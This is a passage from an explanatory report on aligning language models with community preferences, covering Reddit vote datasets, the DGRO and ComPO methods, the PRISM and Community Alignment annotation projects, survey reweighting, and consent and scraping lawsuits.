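The first comment pleased most of its voters and the second split its voters about evenly, yet the first gets 16% of the distribution and the second gets 84%. This is because the second had more exposure, with 195 people voting on it and only 15 on the first. Dividing the distribution in proportion to approval rates would instead give the first comment 55% and the second 45%. Lin and Wei describe no correction for posting time, so an early comment keeps the full advantage of having had longer to collect votes.

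The calculation also assumed that the real votes were known, but the method cannot recover them. Lin and Wei give no formula for estimating $U$ and $D$. The method uses only the comment's net score and the post's share of positive votes, which are identical for the two comments in the example that motivates it. Any formula based on these inputs alone must give both comments the same votes, and therefore 50% each.

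The simplest way to fill the gap would be to assume that voters approve of a comment as often as they approve of the post. A comment with a net score of 5 under a post with 60% upvotes would then have 15 upvotes and 10 downvotes. Smoothing would change nothing, because every comment under the post would have the same approval of 0.6, and the final distribution would follow the net scores. It is unclear whether Lin and Wei did this. They discard any set of options that contains identical scores, so ties never reach the benchmark, but a comment with a slightly higher score than another could still have received far more downvotes. It is safer to read the distributions as estimates of relative popularity than as shares of members holding each opinion.

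### Learning from what a community leaves standing

Many communities have no usable votes. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a method, DGRO, that needs no preference labels. Gerard and Volkova reason that a community's members and moderators constantly ignore, downvote or remove unwelcome responses. The ones that survive should therefore resemble each other, and a response that resembles them is likely to be acceptable.

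DGRO turns this idea into training data in five steps:

1. A language model converts every past response, and the post or conversation it answered, into a list of numbers, or embedding, that places texts of similar meaning close together, as on a map.
2. For a new prompt, the software finds the 150 past conversations nearest to it and collects the community's responses to them.
3. It measures how densely those responses surround each candidate answer.
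4. It labels the candidate in the denser area as preferred and the other as dispreferred. This is a pseudo-pair, since no person has compared the two.
5. Ordinary DPO then tunes a model on the pseudo-pairs.

The third step uses a kernel density estimate. Each past response $x_j$ contributes an amount that falls as its distance from the candidate $x$ grows:

$$\text{density}(x) \propto \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

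The number of neighbouring responses is $k$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. Gerard and Volkova choose $\sigma$ from the median distance between points. Suppose there are three neighbours, and one candidate lies at distances of $0.5\sigma$, $\sigma$ and $\sigma$ from them. Their contributions are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.61, which average 0.70. Another candidate, at distances of $2\sigma$, $2\sigma$ and $3\sigma$, averages 0.09. DGRO would label the first candidate as preferred.

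To check whether density is related to preference, Gerard and Volkova tested it on SHP. They pooled all the training comments, both winners and losers, without labelling which was which. For each test pair, they checked whether the comment in the denser area had the higher score. The table compares this method with density measured over a random sample of the whole forum, and with a reward model trained on SHP's labels. The figures are percentages of pairs ordered correctly, and guessing would score 50.

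| Subreddit | Test pairs | Whole-forum density | Local density (DGRO) | Supervised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 164 | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| r/AskHR | 395 | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 1,987 | 49 | 65 | 72 |
| r/AskSocialScience | 188 | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| r/changemyview | 1,836 | 57 | 61 | 68 |
| r/AskBaking | 1,544 | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| r/AskCulinary | 2,563 | 51 | 57 | 72 |

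On a simple average, local density orders 64% of pairs correctly and the supervised model 72%. Local density nearly matches the supervised model on history, though with only 164 test pairs, and is little better than guessing on cooking. It does better than whole-forum density, which suggests that what a community accepts depends on the question. For example, a sympathetic reply may suit one thread but not another.

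Gerard and Volkova describe the supervised model as trained on human preference annotations, but SHP's labels come from votes. The test therefore shows that density can partly predict vote totals, which exposure and luck can also affect. They also found that density did better when the winning comment's score was many times the loser's, and read this as evidence that it tracks community agreement. But a large ratio can also arise when far more people saw one of the comments. Because the pool included the losing comments, density in this test measures how typical a response is, so an unusual answer gets a low score even if members would have loved it.

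The method is meant for settings where asking people for their preferences is difficult or risky. Gerard and Volkova applied it to support communities for people with eating disorders, using about 9.2 million Reddit posts, 1.6 million posts from specialist forums and 43,000 from Twitter. They also used 8.34 million posts about an ongoing conflict from the Russian-language network VKontakte. The signs of acceptance differed by platform and included upvotes, replies, likes and reposts. For each community, they tuned the small model Pythia-2.8B and compared its answers with those of three alternatives. Three commercial language models judged which answer was more relevant and more authentic. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that DGRO won.

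| Community | Against the untuned model | Against a model shown examples in its prompt | Against a model trained to imitate the community's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4 | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1 | 66.3 | 56.9 |
| Conflict, VKontakte | 80.7 | 59.9 | 55.3 |

The first figure in the last column is 58.8% in the paper's text but 53.8% (±3.1 points) in its results table. The higher figure falls outside that margin, and the lower one seems the better choice because only the table reports its uncertainty. If the lower figure is correct, DGRO on Reddit was only just ahead of a model that simply imitated members' posts.

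The last column is the most informative because it compares DGRO with imitation, which uses the same data without a preference step. DGRO does better than imitation in all four communities, but only slightly, and most of the improvement over an untuned model probably comes from exposure to the community's writing. On 200 examples, the language-model judges agreed with the majority of three domain experts 78% of the time. Gerard and Volkova do not say whether any of the experts belonged to the communities.

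DGRO can also go wrong when no candidate resembles anything the community has accepted. In one eating-disorder community, a conversation was about whether pharmacies could safely sell their own versions of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. The method ranked a sentence explaining the keto diet above a muddled question about a shortage of the drug. Neither was relevant, so the ranking was noise, but DPO would have trained on it like any other pair. An irrelevant diet tip is also a bad thing to reinforce among people with eating disorders. Gerard and Volkova recommend the method only for large, stable communities whose norms suit the purpose, and say that small, polarised or harmful ones still need explicit human supervision.

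### Whose preference a vote records

In any forum, some people vote often and many never vote. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, of whom 50 vote in every thread and the other 950 vote in one thread out of a hundred. An average thread would get 50 votes from the frequent voters and about 10 from everyone else, so 5% of the members would cast 84% of the votes. Reddit's vote totals don't show who voted, so a researcher can't detect this imbalance from them or correct it by reweighting the votes, as a pollster would.

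DGRO has a similar bias towards people who write. Someone who has posted 100 accepted replies contributes 100 points to the map, while someone who only reads contributes none. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that the signal leaves out silent readers, marginalised members and people who have left the community, even though a model trained on it would affect them too. In a support forum, those who left may include people who were hurt by its norms.

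Moderators have more influence than any voter, since a comment they remove can no longer gain upvotes. SHP leaves out comments that moderators wrote, but like any dataset built from surviving comments, it cannot recover the ones they removed. A removal can enforce a rule that most members support, as may well be the case with the strict standards of r/AskHistorians, or it can reflect one volunteer's taste, and the two cannot be distinguished from the surviving comments.

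Those who do vote also influence each other. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested this in a randomised experiment on a news website similar to Reddit. The five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments. They altered the displayed ratings of some comments at random and watched how later readers voted. MIT News reports that the next reader was 32% more likely to rate a comment favourably if the researchers had raised its rating, and that these comments ended with average ratings 25% higher than untouched ones. Lowered ratings did not have a matching effect, because other readers corrected them. The altered ratings also led more people to vote, so changed opinions explain only part of the result.

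Two equally good comments can finish with different totals because one of them got a lucky first vote. Taylor (2013) calls this path dependence in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary of the experiment. ComPRed's ratio filter offers some protection. If an early vote lifts one of the two comments from 20 to 25, the ratio between them is only 1.25 and the filter discards the pair. But the 25% increase is an average, and comments with a raised rating were also 30% more likely to end up with a very high one, so some pairs separated by an early vote will pass the filter. The timing rule does not prevent this, because a later comment can also get a lucky first vote.

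Herding also depended on the subject, appearing in stories about politics, culture and society, and business, but not in those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". ComPRed's forums on politics and on gender and sexuality, which seem closest to the affected subjects, supply 69% of its pairs. Stanford's documentation says that independent voters who could not see the current score might have produced different preferences, and that it is unclear whether herding changes people's views permanently or only for a moment.

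People can also manipulate an open voting system. Sinan Aral, one of the experimenters, warned in 2013 that political operatives and marketers could profit from inflated ratings, and Gerard and Volkova worry that coordinated voting could poison training data. This would take little effort in a quiet forum. If an earlier and a later comment each have 2 upvotes, two extra accounts can raise the later one to 4, which satisfies ComPRed's rule and creates a preference pair. The cap of five pairs per thread limits the damage within each thread, but not across a forum.

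In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 26% of US adults said they used Reddit, up from 18% four years earlier, and men were more likely than women to use it, according to Slashdot's *New Research Finds America's Top Social Media Sites*. According to Stanford's documentation, users come disproportionately from developed, Western and English-speaking countries, and no demographic breakdown exists for individual subreddits. These limits matter most when a forum's votes are used to represent a demographic group. Kumar and colleagues included the forums on gender partly to study demographic differences, but nothing prevents men from voting in r/AskWomen, and the women who vote there are a small, self-selected part of all women. At best, votes statistically represent a forum's voters, and they represent everyone else much less well.

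### Consent, deletion and ownership

Members who vote have not agreed to speak for their community, and most had no reason to think that their votes would train a language model. Gerard and Volkova say that researchers should not treat acceptance as endorsement or consent, but they also count it in DGRO's favour that implicit signals avoid the consent problems of asking vulnerable people to annotate. Nobody has to relive a distressing experience to label data, but that does not show that members consent, and consent matters more to members of an eating-disorder forum than to most people. An ethics board approved the wider study and clinicians helped to select the data, but neither can consent for the members. For deployment, Gerard and Volkova call for openness about the use of community data, ways to object or opt out where feasible, and consultation with the people affected before anyone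 uses the method on mental-health forums.

Opting out after the data are collected is difficult. ComPRed excludes comments that users had deleted before collection, and SHP excludes comments from deleted accounts. Neither step helps someone who deletes a comment later, because copies of the data are already in circulation. Kumar and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to make a trained model unlearn a preference that came from such a comment. Voters have even less control, because the datasets contain only vote totals, which protect voters' privacy but also prevent anyone from finding and removing a particular person's vote.

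It is also unclear who could have given permission. Stanford's researchers collected SHP without any agreement with Reddit. They relied on the early 2023 terms for Reddit's programming interface, under which users owned their content and developers had a revocable licence to copy and display it. Kumar and colleagues used data from Pushshift, a service that archived Reddit, and describe it as the last licensed public Reddit dataset. But Stanford's researchers write in their documentation that, to their knowledge, Pushshift's data came without a licence. Pushshift's interface has since closed to this kind of use, but Lin and Wei obtained posts from as late as September 2025 through Reddit's official interface.

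Reddit now sells access to its content and sues companies it accuses of taking that content without permission. In 2025 it sued Anthropic for breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition, among other claims. According to the National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), Reddit says Anthropic broke its user agreement by scraping the site to train its Claude models, while Google and OpenAI had signed licences. Anthropic replied that these were really copyright claims, which federal law would override.

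In September 2026 a San Francisco judge largely rejected that argument and let most of the case proceed, as Berg (2026) reported in *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*. The judge found that the claims for breach of contract, interference and unfair competition involved more than unauthorised copying. Reddit will have to amend its claims for unjust enrichment and for interference with its property. The ruling does not decide whether Anthropic did anything unlawful. (Reports disagree about the court. The National Law Review places the case in federal court, while Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that Anthropic failed to keep it there.)

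In a second case, a federal judge in Manhattan largely declined in July 2026 to dismiss Reddit's suit accusing SerpApi of scraping Reddit content to sell to the AI company Perplexity (Weld, 2026, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

If Reddit wins, developers will have a stronger reason to buy a licence before they collect threads and votes. But the claims are Reddit's, and they rest largely on its own agreements and business interests. A win would settle whether developers need Reddit's permission, but it would not give members of r/AskWomen or an eating-disorder forum a say in whether Reddit grants it, or in how a model trained on their votes represents them.

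## Preferences collected by asking members of chosen groups

Forum votes come from whoever happened to be reading. A developer can instead recruit people, record their backgrounds and ask them to choose between answers. Participants see all the options, agree to take part and are usually paid. The developer can also set quotas, for example by requiring half of the participants to be women. But who takes part depends on the recruitment firm, the pay, the language of the instructions and the choice of countries.

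### PRISM: ratings linked to people's backgrounds

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The team recruited participants through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and other details, and described in their own words what they valued and how an AI model should behave. Most then held six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something that people around them disagreed about.

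Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The model with the highest score continued the conversation. A researcher can turn these scores into preference pairs and can also see how strong each preference was. For example, scores of 80, 75 and 20 give three pairs, but the pairs alone would not show that the first two answers were nearly tied. Scores are harder to compare between people, since two people may give different scores to answers they like equally.

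Because each rating is linked to a known person, Kirk and colleagues could test how the choice of people affects how the models rank. When they counted only US participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven in Asia. Random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of these regional shifts may be noise.

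They then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew a group from the US or UK sample, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and calculated how well it suited the whole sample and parts of it. They repeated this for random groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and for groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over.

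In the US sample, larger groups tended to choose better models for the population, but groups of 100 men chose worse ones than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose models that suited the whole sample better than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white group. No choice of group could have pleased everyone, because people chose even the most popular model in the US sample at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

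PRISM also has limitations. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Prolific could match samples to census figures only in the UK and the US, and only on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same answers.

### A survey of 15,000 people and 21 models

However well a sample is chosen, its members can't express a preference for an answer they aren't offered. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. The team, most of whom worked at Meta, began by comparing the answers people prefer with the answers models usually give.

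The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for tips on public speaking. Each participant saw 20 of them in a local language and chose one of four answers to each.

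For 70% of the prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- **Traditional or secular-rational:** religion, family and authority at one end, and reason and openness to social change at the other.
- **Survival or self-expression:** economic and physical security at one end, and individual autonomy and diversity at the other.

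The researchers selected one answer for each end of the dimension and one balanced answer. The fourth answer was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. Someone who chose two secular-rational answers and one balanced answer would average 0.83.

The 21 models answered the same prompts freely. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. In a check on the hand-picked answers, it agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. People's scores covered all four combinations of values in every country, but the models' English answers fell almost entirely into one, secular-rational and self-expression. Zhang and colleagues calculate that these answers match only 41% of people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French,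 Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the US and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave people two options of that kind. Random choice would have picked the default only 25% of the time, so people in every country liked something about it. With these choices included, preferences shift towards self-expression, although many people remain on the survival side, and preferences stay balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

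Chance also affects people's scores more than the models'. An average participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions. If Americans chose the default as often on these prompts as on the rest, only five or six choices remain for each person, or about three per dimension. With three choices each, 30% of people choosing at random would score below 0.2 or above 0.8. A model's score averages over all the relevant prompts, which reduces the effect of chance. The survey is therefore good evidence that people often choose answers that models rarely write, but weaker evidence about how far individuals consistently differ.

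### Why similar answers hide different values

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One group of users wants an answer that affirms their faith, and another wants a secular one. If a model writes four secular answers, members of both groups have to choose among them, and the data record only which tone or length they liked. Collecting more choices among secular answers would not show how either group would have scored a religious one.

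Developers usually generate these candidate answers independently, by running the same prompt several times with some randomness in word choice. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average across the models, a set of four answers included one expressing traditional values 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. More randomness did not reliably raise these rates, because different words can express the same values.

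If the chance of a traditional answer were the same for every prompt, a 15% success rate with four answers would mean that about 4% of individual answers were traditional. A developer would then need 23 independent answers for a 60% chance of including at least one, far too many for an annotator to compare.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, or contrasting-answer sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It works as follows:

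1. The developer gives the model a prompt and asks for several answers at once that represent diverse values, without naming any values.
2. The instructions also ask for answers that make sense on their own and don't announce a perspective.
3. The model writes the answers in sequence, so each one depends on those before it.
4. Software splits the text into separate answers.
5. An annotator picks the best. That answer forms a preference pair with each of the others, so a set of four gives three pairs.

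GPT-4o independently answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, each time beginning with "Of course!" and asking what was on the user's mind. Its contrasting answers included a suggestion to work for just five minutes and a remark that slowing down for a conversation can be valuable in itself. Across the models, 60% of contrasting sets included a traditional answer and 53% included a survival answer.

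Zhang and colleagues tested whether the wider choice improved training by pairing PRISM's prompts with three different sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always preferred one particular value. They tuned Llama models on the resulting data, and GPT-4o then judged whether the tuned model or the original expressed that value more. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the tuned model won when they used DPO on Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 50 means tuning made no difference.

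| Preferred value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Traditional | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Self-expression | 59.0 | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Survival | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |

One model writing contrasting answers was more useful than 21 models writing independently. This held in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. In the exception, a smaller Llama model received examples of survival answers in its prompt, and the contrasting set scored 42.8% while the 21-model set scored 49.4%.

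Using GPT-4o both to label the data and to grade the results is reasonable here, because GPT-4o judged all three datasets. But the experiment used no human annotators and covered only two dimensions of value. Zhang and colleagues accept that their case for contrasting answers is weaker than their case against independent ones. Also, if a small community would prefer an answer that Llama doesn't write even when asked for variety, its members still can't choose it.

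### Who supplied the Community Alignment data

Zhang and colleagues used contrasting answers to build the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons, each a choice among four answers. All four were contrasting, except for the opening message of a conversation, where one was the model's default. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Zhang and colleagues call the dataset the largest and most representative of its kind.

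The choices came from 3,603 annotators: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. A data-labelling company hired them and paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, but some did many more, up to 249. If a developer gives every conversation equal weight in training, the busiest annotator has nearly ten times the influence of the median one.

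Unlike PRISM, the dataset includes 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. However, the instructions for generating the shared prompts ruled out subjects including politics, health and civil rights. The shared prompts therefore omit some of the questions on which communities disagree most, although annotators could raise them in their own prompts.

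Despite the dataset's name, the researchers asked annotators to rely only on their own opinions, not to answer for a community. They recorded each person's choices separately, along with details such as country, age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation. A "community" in this dataset is therefore a demographic group that a researcher assembles afterwards, rather than a forum or an organisation. Demographic labels can be weak predictors of an individual member's preferences.

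Country may be an especially poor label for people's preferences. In the 15,000-person survey, the two value dimensions explained little of how countries differed on everyday prompts, even though they came from research on such differences. Most of the variation was among people in the same country, so a developer who made one model for France and another for Brazil might miss most of the disagreement.

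Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators to resemble each country's users of generative AI, so the target excluded people who don't use it. Even this narrower target was difficult to meet. Men made up 69% of the Indian annotators, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In every country, about three-quarters of annotators or more had completed some form of post-secondary education.

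Annotators also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company required English explanations for its quality checks. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but the dataset leaves out Hindi and Portuguese speakers who know no English.

The researchers ran a second round of recruitment aimed at under-represented groups. They then selected a subset of 2,215 annotators whose age, gender and ethnicity were close to the targets. They did not balance the subset on education or politics, and they warn against treating it as fully representative.

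### How surveys turn answers into group distributions

Existing opinion surveys also provide data about groups, often with more careful sampling than an annotation project can afford. They record the share of a group that chose each option.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center. It has 1,498 questions and gives separate results for 60 US groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. For each question $q$, they calculate a group's distribution as follows:

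$$D_G(q) = \sum_{h \in G} w_h\,F(h,q)$$

Here $F(h,q)$ is person $h$'s answer, written as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The weight $w_h$ sets how much that person counts, and the weights in a group add up to 1. Suppose a group has three respondents with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first and third answer "yes" and the second answers "no", the distribution is 70% yes and 30% no. With equal weights, it would be 67% and 33%. Santurkar and colleagues use the weights that Pew supplies to correct for some people being more likely than others to end up in the sample.

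*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did something similar for countries. Its GlobalOpinionQA dataset combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, it gives the share of a country's respondents who chose each option, counting every respondent equally. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

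These figures show how divided a country is, but not which people hold which views. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging within a country hides this variation, and say it is unclear what to do when people in a country disagree.

Survey opinions also differ from preferences about a chatbot's answers. Someone may tell Pew that religion is important to them and still not want a chatbot to bring it up when they ask for travel advice. The small differences that Zhang and colleagues found between countries are a reason not to infer one from the other. Developers can still use the distributions of survey answers directly, and some training methods, such as group preference optimisation, learn from multiple-choice answers like these.

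### Quotas, reweighting and their limits

A sample rarely matches the group it is meant to resemble. A developer can set quotas before recruiting, or reweight the answers afterwards so that under-represented people count for more. Suppose a union has 10,000 members, and a developer asks 200 volunteers whether they prefer short answers to long ones. Young members are the most likely to volunteer:

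| Age | Members | Volunteers | Prefer short answers | Weight per volunteer | Members per volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 5,000 (50%) | 140 (70%) | 98 (70%) | 0.71 | 36 |
| 40 to 64 | 3,000 (30%) | 50 (25%) | 20 (40%) | 1.2 | 60 |
| 65 and over | 2,000 (20%) | 10 (5%) | 2 (20%) | 4 | 200 |

Without weights, 120 of the 200 volunteers, or 60%, prefer short answers. Each weight is the age group's share of the union divided by its share of the sample. The weighted result is $0.5 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 51\%$, so the apparent majority for short answers almost disappears.

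Using quotas to recruit 100 members under 40, 60 in the middle group and 40 aged 65 or over would have given the same estimate and made it steadier. With only ten older volunteers, one of them changing their mind moves the union's result by two percentage points, compared with half a point if there are 40.

Neither method can supply the preferences of a group that nobody sampled. If no member over 64 had volunteered, there would have been no answers from that group to reweight, and the result from the other two groups would have been 59%. The same problem arises when the missing people share a trait that the quotas don't cover. For example, adding more Brazilian women to Community Alignment does not add any who speak no English.

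A sample can also meet its quotas and still leave out part of the population. If half of a sample are women and a fifth are over 65, both shares may match the population even though all the older participants are men. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models they tested poorly reflected the opinions of several groups, including people over 65 and widowed people. They note that one OpenAI annotation project had almost no workers over 65, and suggest that widowed people may be just as hard to recruit through the usual companies. A quota for older people would not necessarily fix this, since a company could fill it with married people who are comfortable online.

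A sample can include a group but have too few of its members to represent it reliably. The Community Alignment data contain about two Indigenous annotators from Brazil. The balanced subset has about 46 people aged 55 or over from India, a country of more than 1.4 billion people. A developer could weight these people's preferences so that their share of the data matched their share of the population, but this would also amplify whatever is unusual about them. If both Indigenous annotators happened to prefer formal answers, the weighted data would show a unanimous Indigenous preference for formality.

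## Training a model on community preferences

If a developer has preference pairs labelled by community but ignores the labels and runs ordinary DPO, the result is one pooled model for everyone. Researchers have put the labels to use in three main designs:

- **An identifier in the prompt.** One model serves every community, and the community's name goes before the user's question.
- **An adapter for each community.** The communities share a model, but each has its own adapter, trained only on that community's data.
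- **A module that learns from a few examples.** A small extra model looks at some of a group's known preferences and predicts the others.

The choice of method matters most to communities with little data. Unlike a separate adapter, an identifier lets a small forum benefit from the data of larger ones. The module suits groups with hardly any data.

### ComPO: a forum's name before the question

Kumar and colleagues presented ComPO at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. They trained on ComPRed, their dataset of pairs inferred from Reddit votes, and started from Llama-2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Training had two stages:

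1. **Supervised tuning.** The model read a subreddit's name followed by a question, and learned to reproduce the comment that had won the pair. The result served as the reference model for the next stage.
2. **DPO.** The model then went through ordinary DPO on the preference pairs, again with the name before each question and with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

To use the tuned model, a developer puts a subreddit's name before a new question. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each of ComPRed's five themes, each covering between 5 and 71 subreddits. Training took between 2 and 36 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the theme.

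The only change to the DPO loss is that each probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ becomes $\pi(y \mid c,x)$, where $c$ is the community's name.

In the earlier example, 90% of one forum and 30% of the other prefer answer A. If both forums supply the same number of pairs, 60% of all pairs favour A. Without forum names in the training data, the best score gap under DPO is about 0.41 for both forums, as in the earlier 60/40 example. If the data includes the names, the model can learn a different gap for each forum. The best gap is then 2.20 in favour of A for the first forum and 0.85 in favour of B for the second.

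All forums in a theme share the same adjustable parameters, so training on a preference pair from r/AskMen also changes how the model answers for r/AskWomen. This helps if members of the two forums prefer similar answers and hurts if they don't.

Kumar and colleagues identified each forum by its ordinary name instead of inventing a new symbol for it, citing earlier research in which existing words worked just as well. A name also carries meaning, since Llama-2 had already been trained on many uses of the word "conservative" before it was trained on any votes from r/Conservative. That could help with a forum that has few preference pairs, but it could also lead the model to rely on a stereotype where data is missing.

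In one test question, a member of r/Conservative asked for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. The DPO model without subreddit names recommended CNN, the New York Times, the BBC and others. ComPO, which was given the name, recommended Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News, and all three human judges thought the forum would prefer that answer. But the member had asked about accuracy, and votes only measure which sources the forum likes.

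### How much the name helped

As a simpler test before training ComPO, Kumar and colleagues trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name and counted how often each one scored the winning comment in a new pair higher.

They then compared ComPO with a DPO model trained on the same pairs without subreddit names. GPT-4 judged the answers. It received the subreddit's name, the question and the two answers in random order, and predicted which answer would get more upvotes there. In a third test, ComPO answered each question once with the right subreddit name and once with the name of a random subreddit from the same theme. All figures in the table are percentages.

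| Theme | Reward model accuracy without name | Accuracy with name | ComPO's wins against DPO | Wins for a random name against the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |

The name barely improved the reward models. The 1.1-point gain for history is about 8 of 714 test pairs, which could easily be chance. The 1.2-point gain for gender and sexuality is less likely to be chance, because it is about 220 of 18,412 pairs.

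ComPO beat DPO in 55% to 62% of direct comparisons, but the two did almost equally well against the same opponents. Against a model that had only the supervised stage, without names, ComPO's win rate was 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points higher than DPO's. Against the supervised-only model with names, their win rates were within 0.6 points of each other in every theme.

These results are inconsistent with each model having a single underlying quality score. In finance, DPO beat the supervised model without names 56.1% of the time, and ComPO beat DPO 56.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ComPO should then have beaten the supervised model about 62.5% of the time, but it did so only 57.0% of the time. Perhaps GPT-4's judgments reflected how well an answer suited the forum mainly when the two answers were otherwise similar. Either way, the head-to-head figures are a generous measure of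 what the name adds.

Adding the forum's name during supervised tuning alone made little difference. The model tuned with names won 49.6% to 52.2% of comparisons with the model tuned without them, except in history, where it won 55.2%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model needs the preference stage to adapt to a forum.

The random-name test is good evidence that ComPO uses the name, but weaker evidence that the model has learned a forum's values, because a wrong name can make an answer worse for simpler reasons. For example, a British user's question about pensions might get an answer about Australian ones if it is labelled r/ausfinance. Kumar and colleagues also take the test to show that answering for the wrong community harms the user. But they compared a wrong name only with the right one, so a wrong name might still be better than no name.

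### What the human judges were asked to guess

Kumar and colleagues also had people compare ComPO with DPO on about 30 questions from each of eight subreddits: r/Conservative, r/AskALiberal, r/AskMen, r/AskWomen, r/History, r/AskHistorians, r/personalfinance and r/povertyfinance. Three annotators judged each question. Of the 717 judgements, 46.5% favoured ComPO, 37.1% favoured DPO and the rest were ties.

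The lead is 9.4 points. Three people judged each question and partly agreed, so the 717 judgements carry less information than 717 independent ones would. A rough calculation that allows for this gives a margin of error of about 9 points, slightly less than the lead. The largest lead was in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, but it is based on only 29 questions.

Some of ComPO's lead over DPO may come from producing fewer broken answers rather than from matching community preferences better. At least one annotator marked the answer as gibberish or repetitive in 18.8% of cases for DPO and 14.2% for ComPO.

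Kumar and colleagues wanted community members as judges but could not recruit enough, so they looked for Reddit users who resembled the members, such as women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative. Only 13% of the annotators used the subreddit daily, and 42% were new to it. The newcomers spent a few minutes reading its posts and looking at vote counts before they started.

Kumar and colleagues told the annotators to predict which answer would get more upvotes, rather than choose the one they liked better, and to imagine a typical member if they found the prediction difficult. A newcomer's judgement is therefore a guess about other people, and the forum's own members had no say in it. The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This may overstate their agreement, because the researchers sometimes recruited more than three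 people for a batch and kept the three who agreed most.

The history results give the clearest reason not to rely on GPT-4 alone for evaluation. With GPT-4 as judge, ComPO had its highest win rate on history, but the human results for the two history forums were mixed. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the history dataset or the model may have been too small.

### When the question already reveals the forum

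Giving the model the subreddit's name should help more when the question doesn't already suggest which community it came from. A question about how often to feed a tarantula probably comes from r/tarantulas, and the model can infer that without the name. A question about whether the government taxes people too much could come from many political forums, whose members would upvote different answers.

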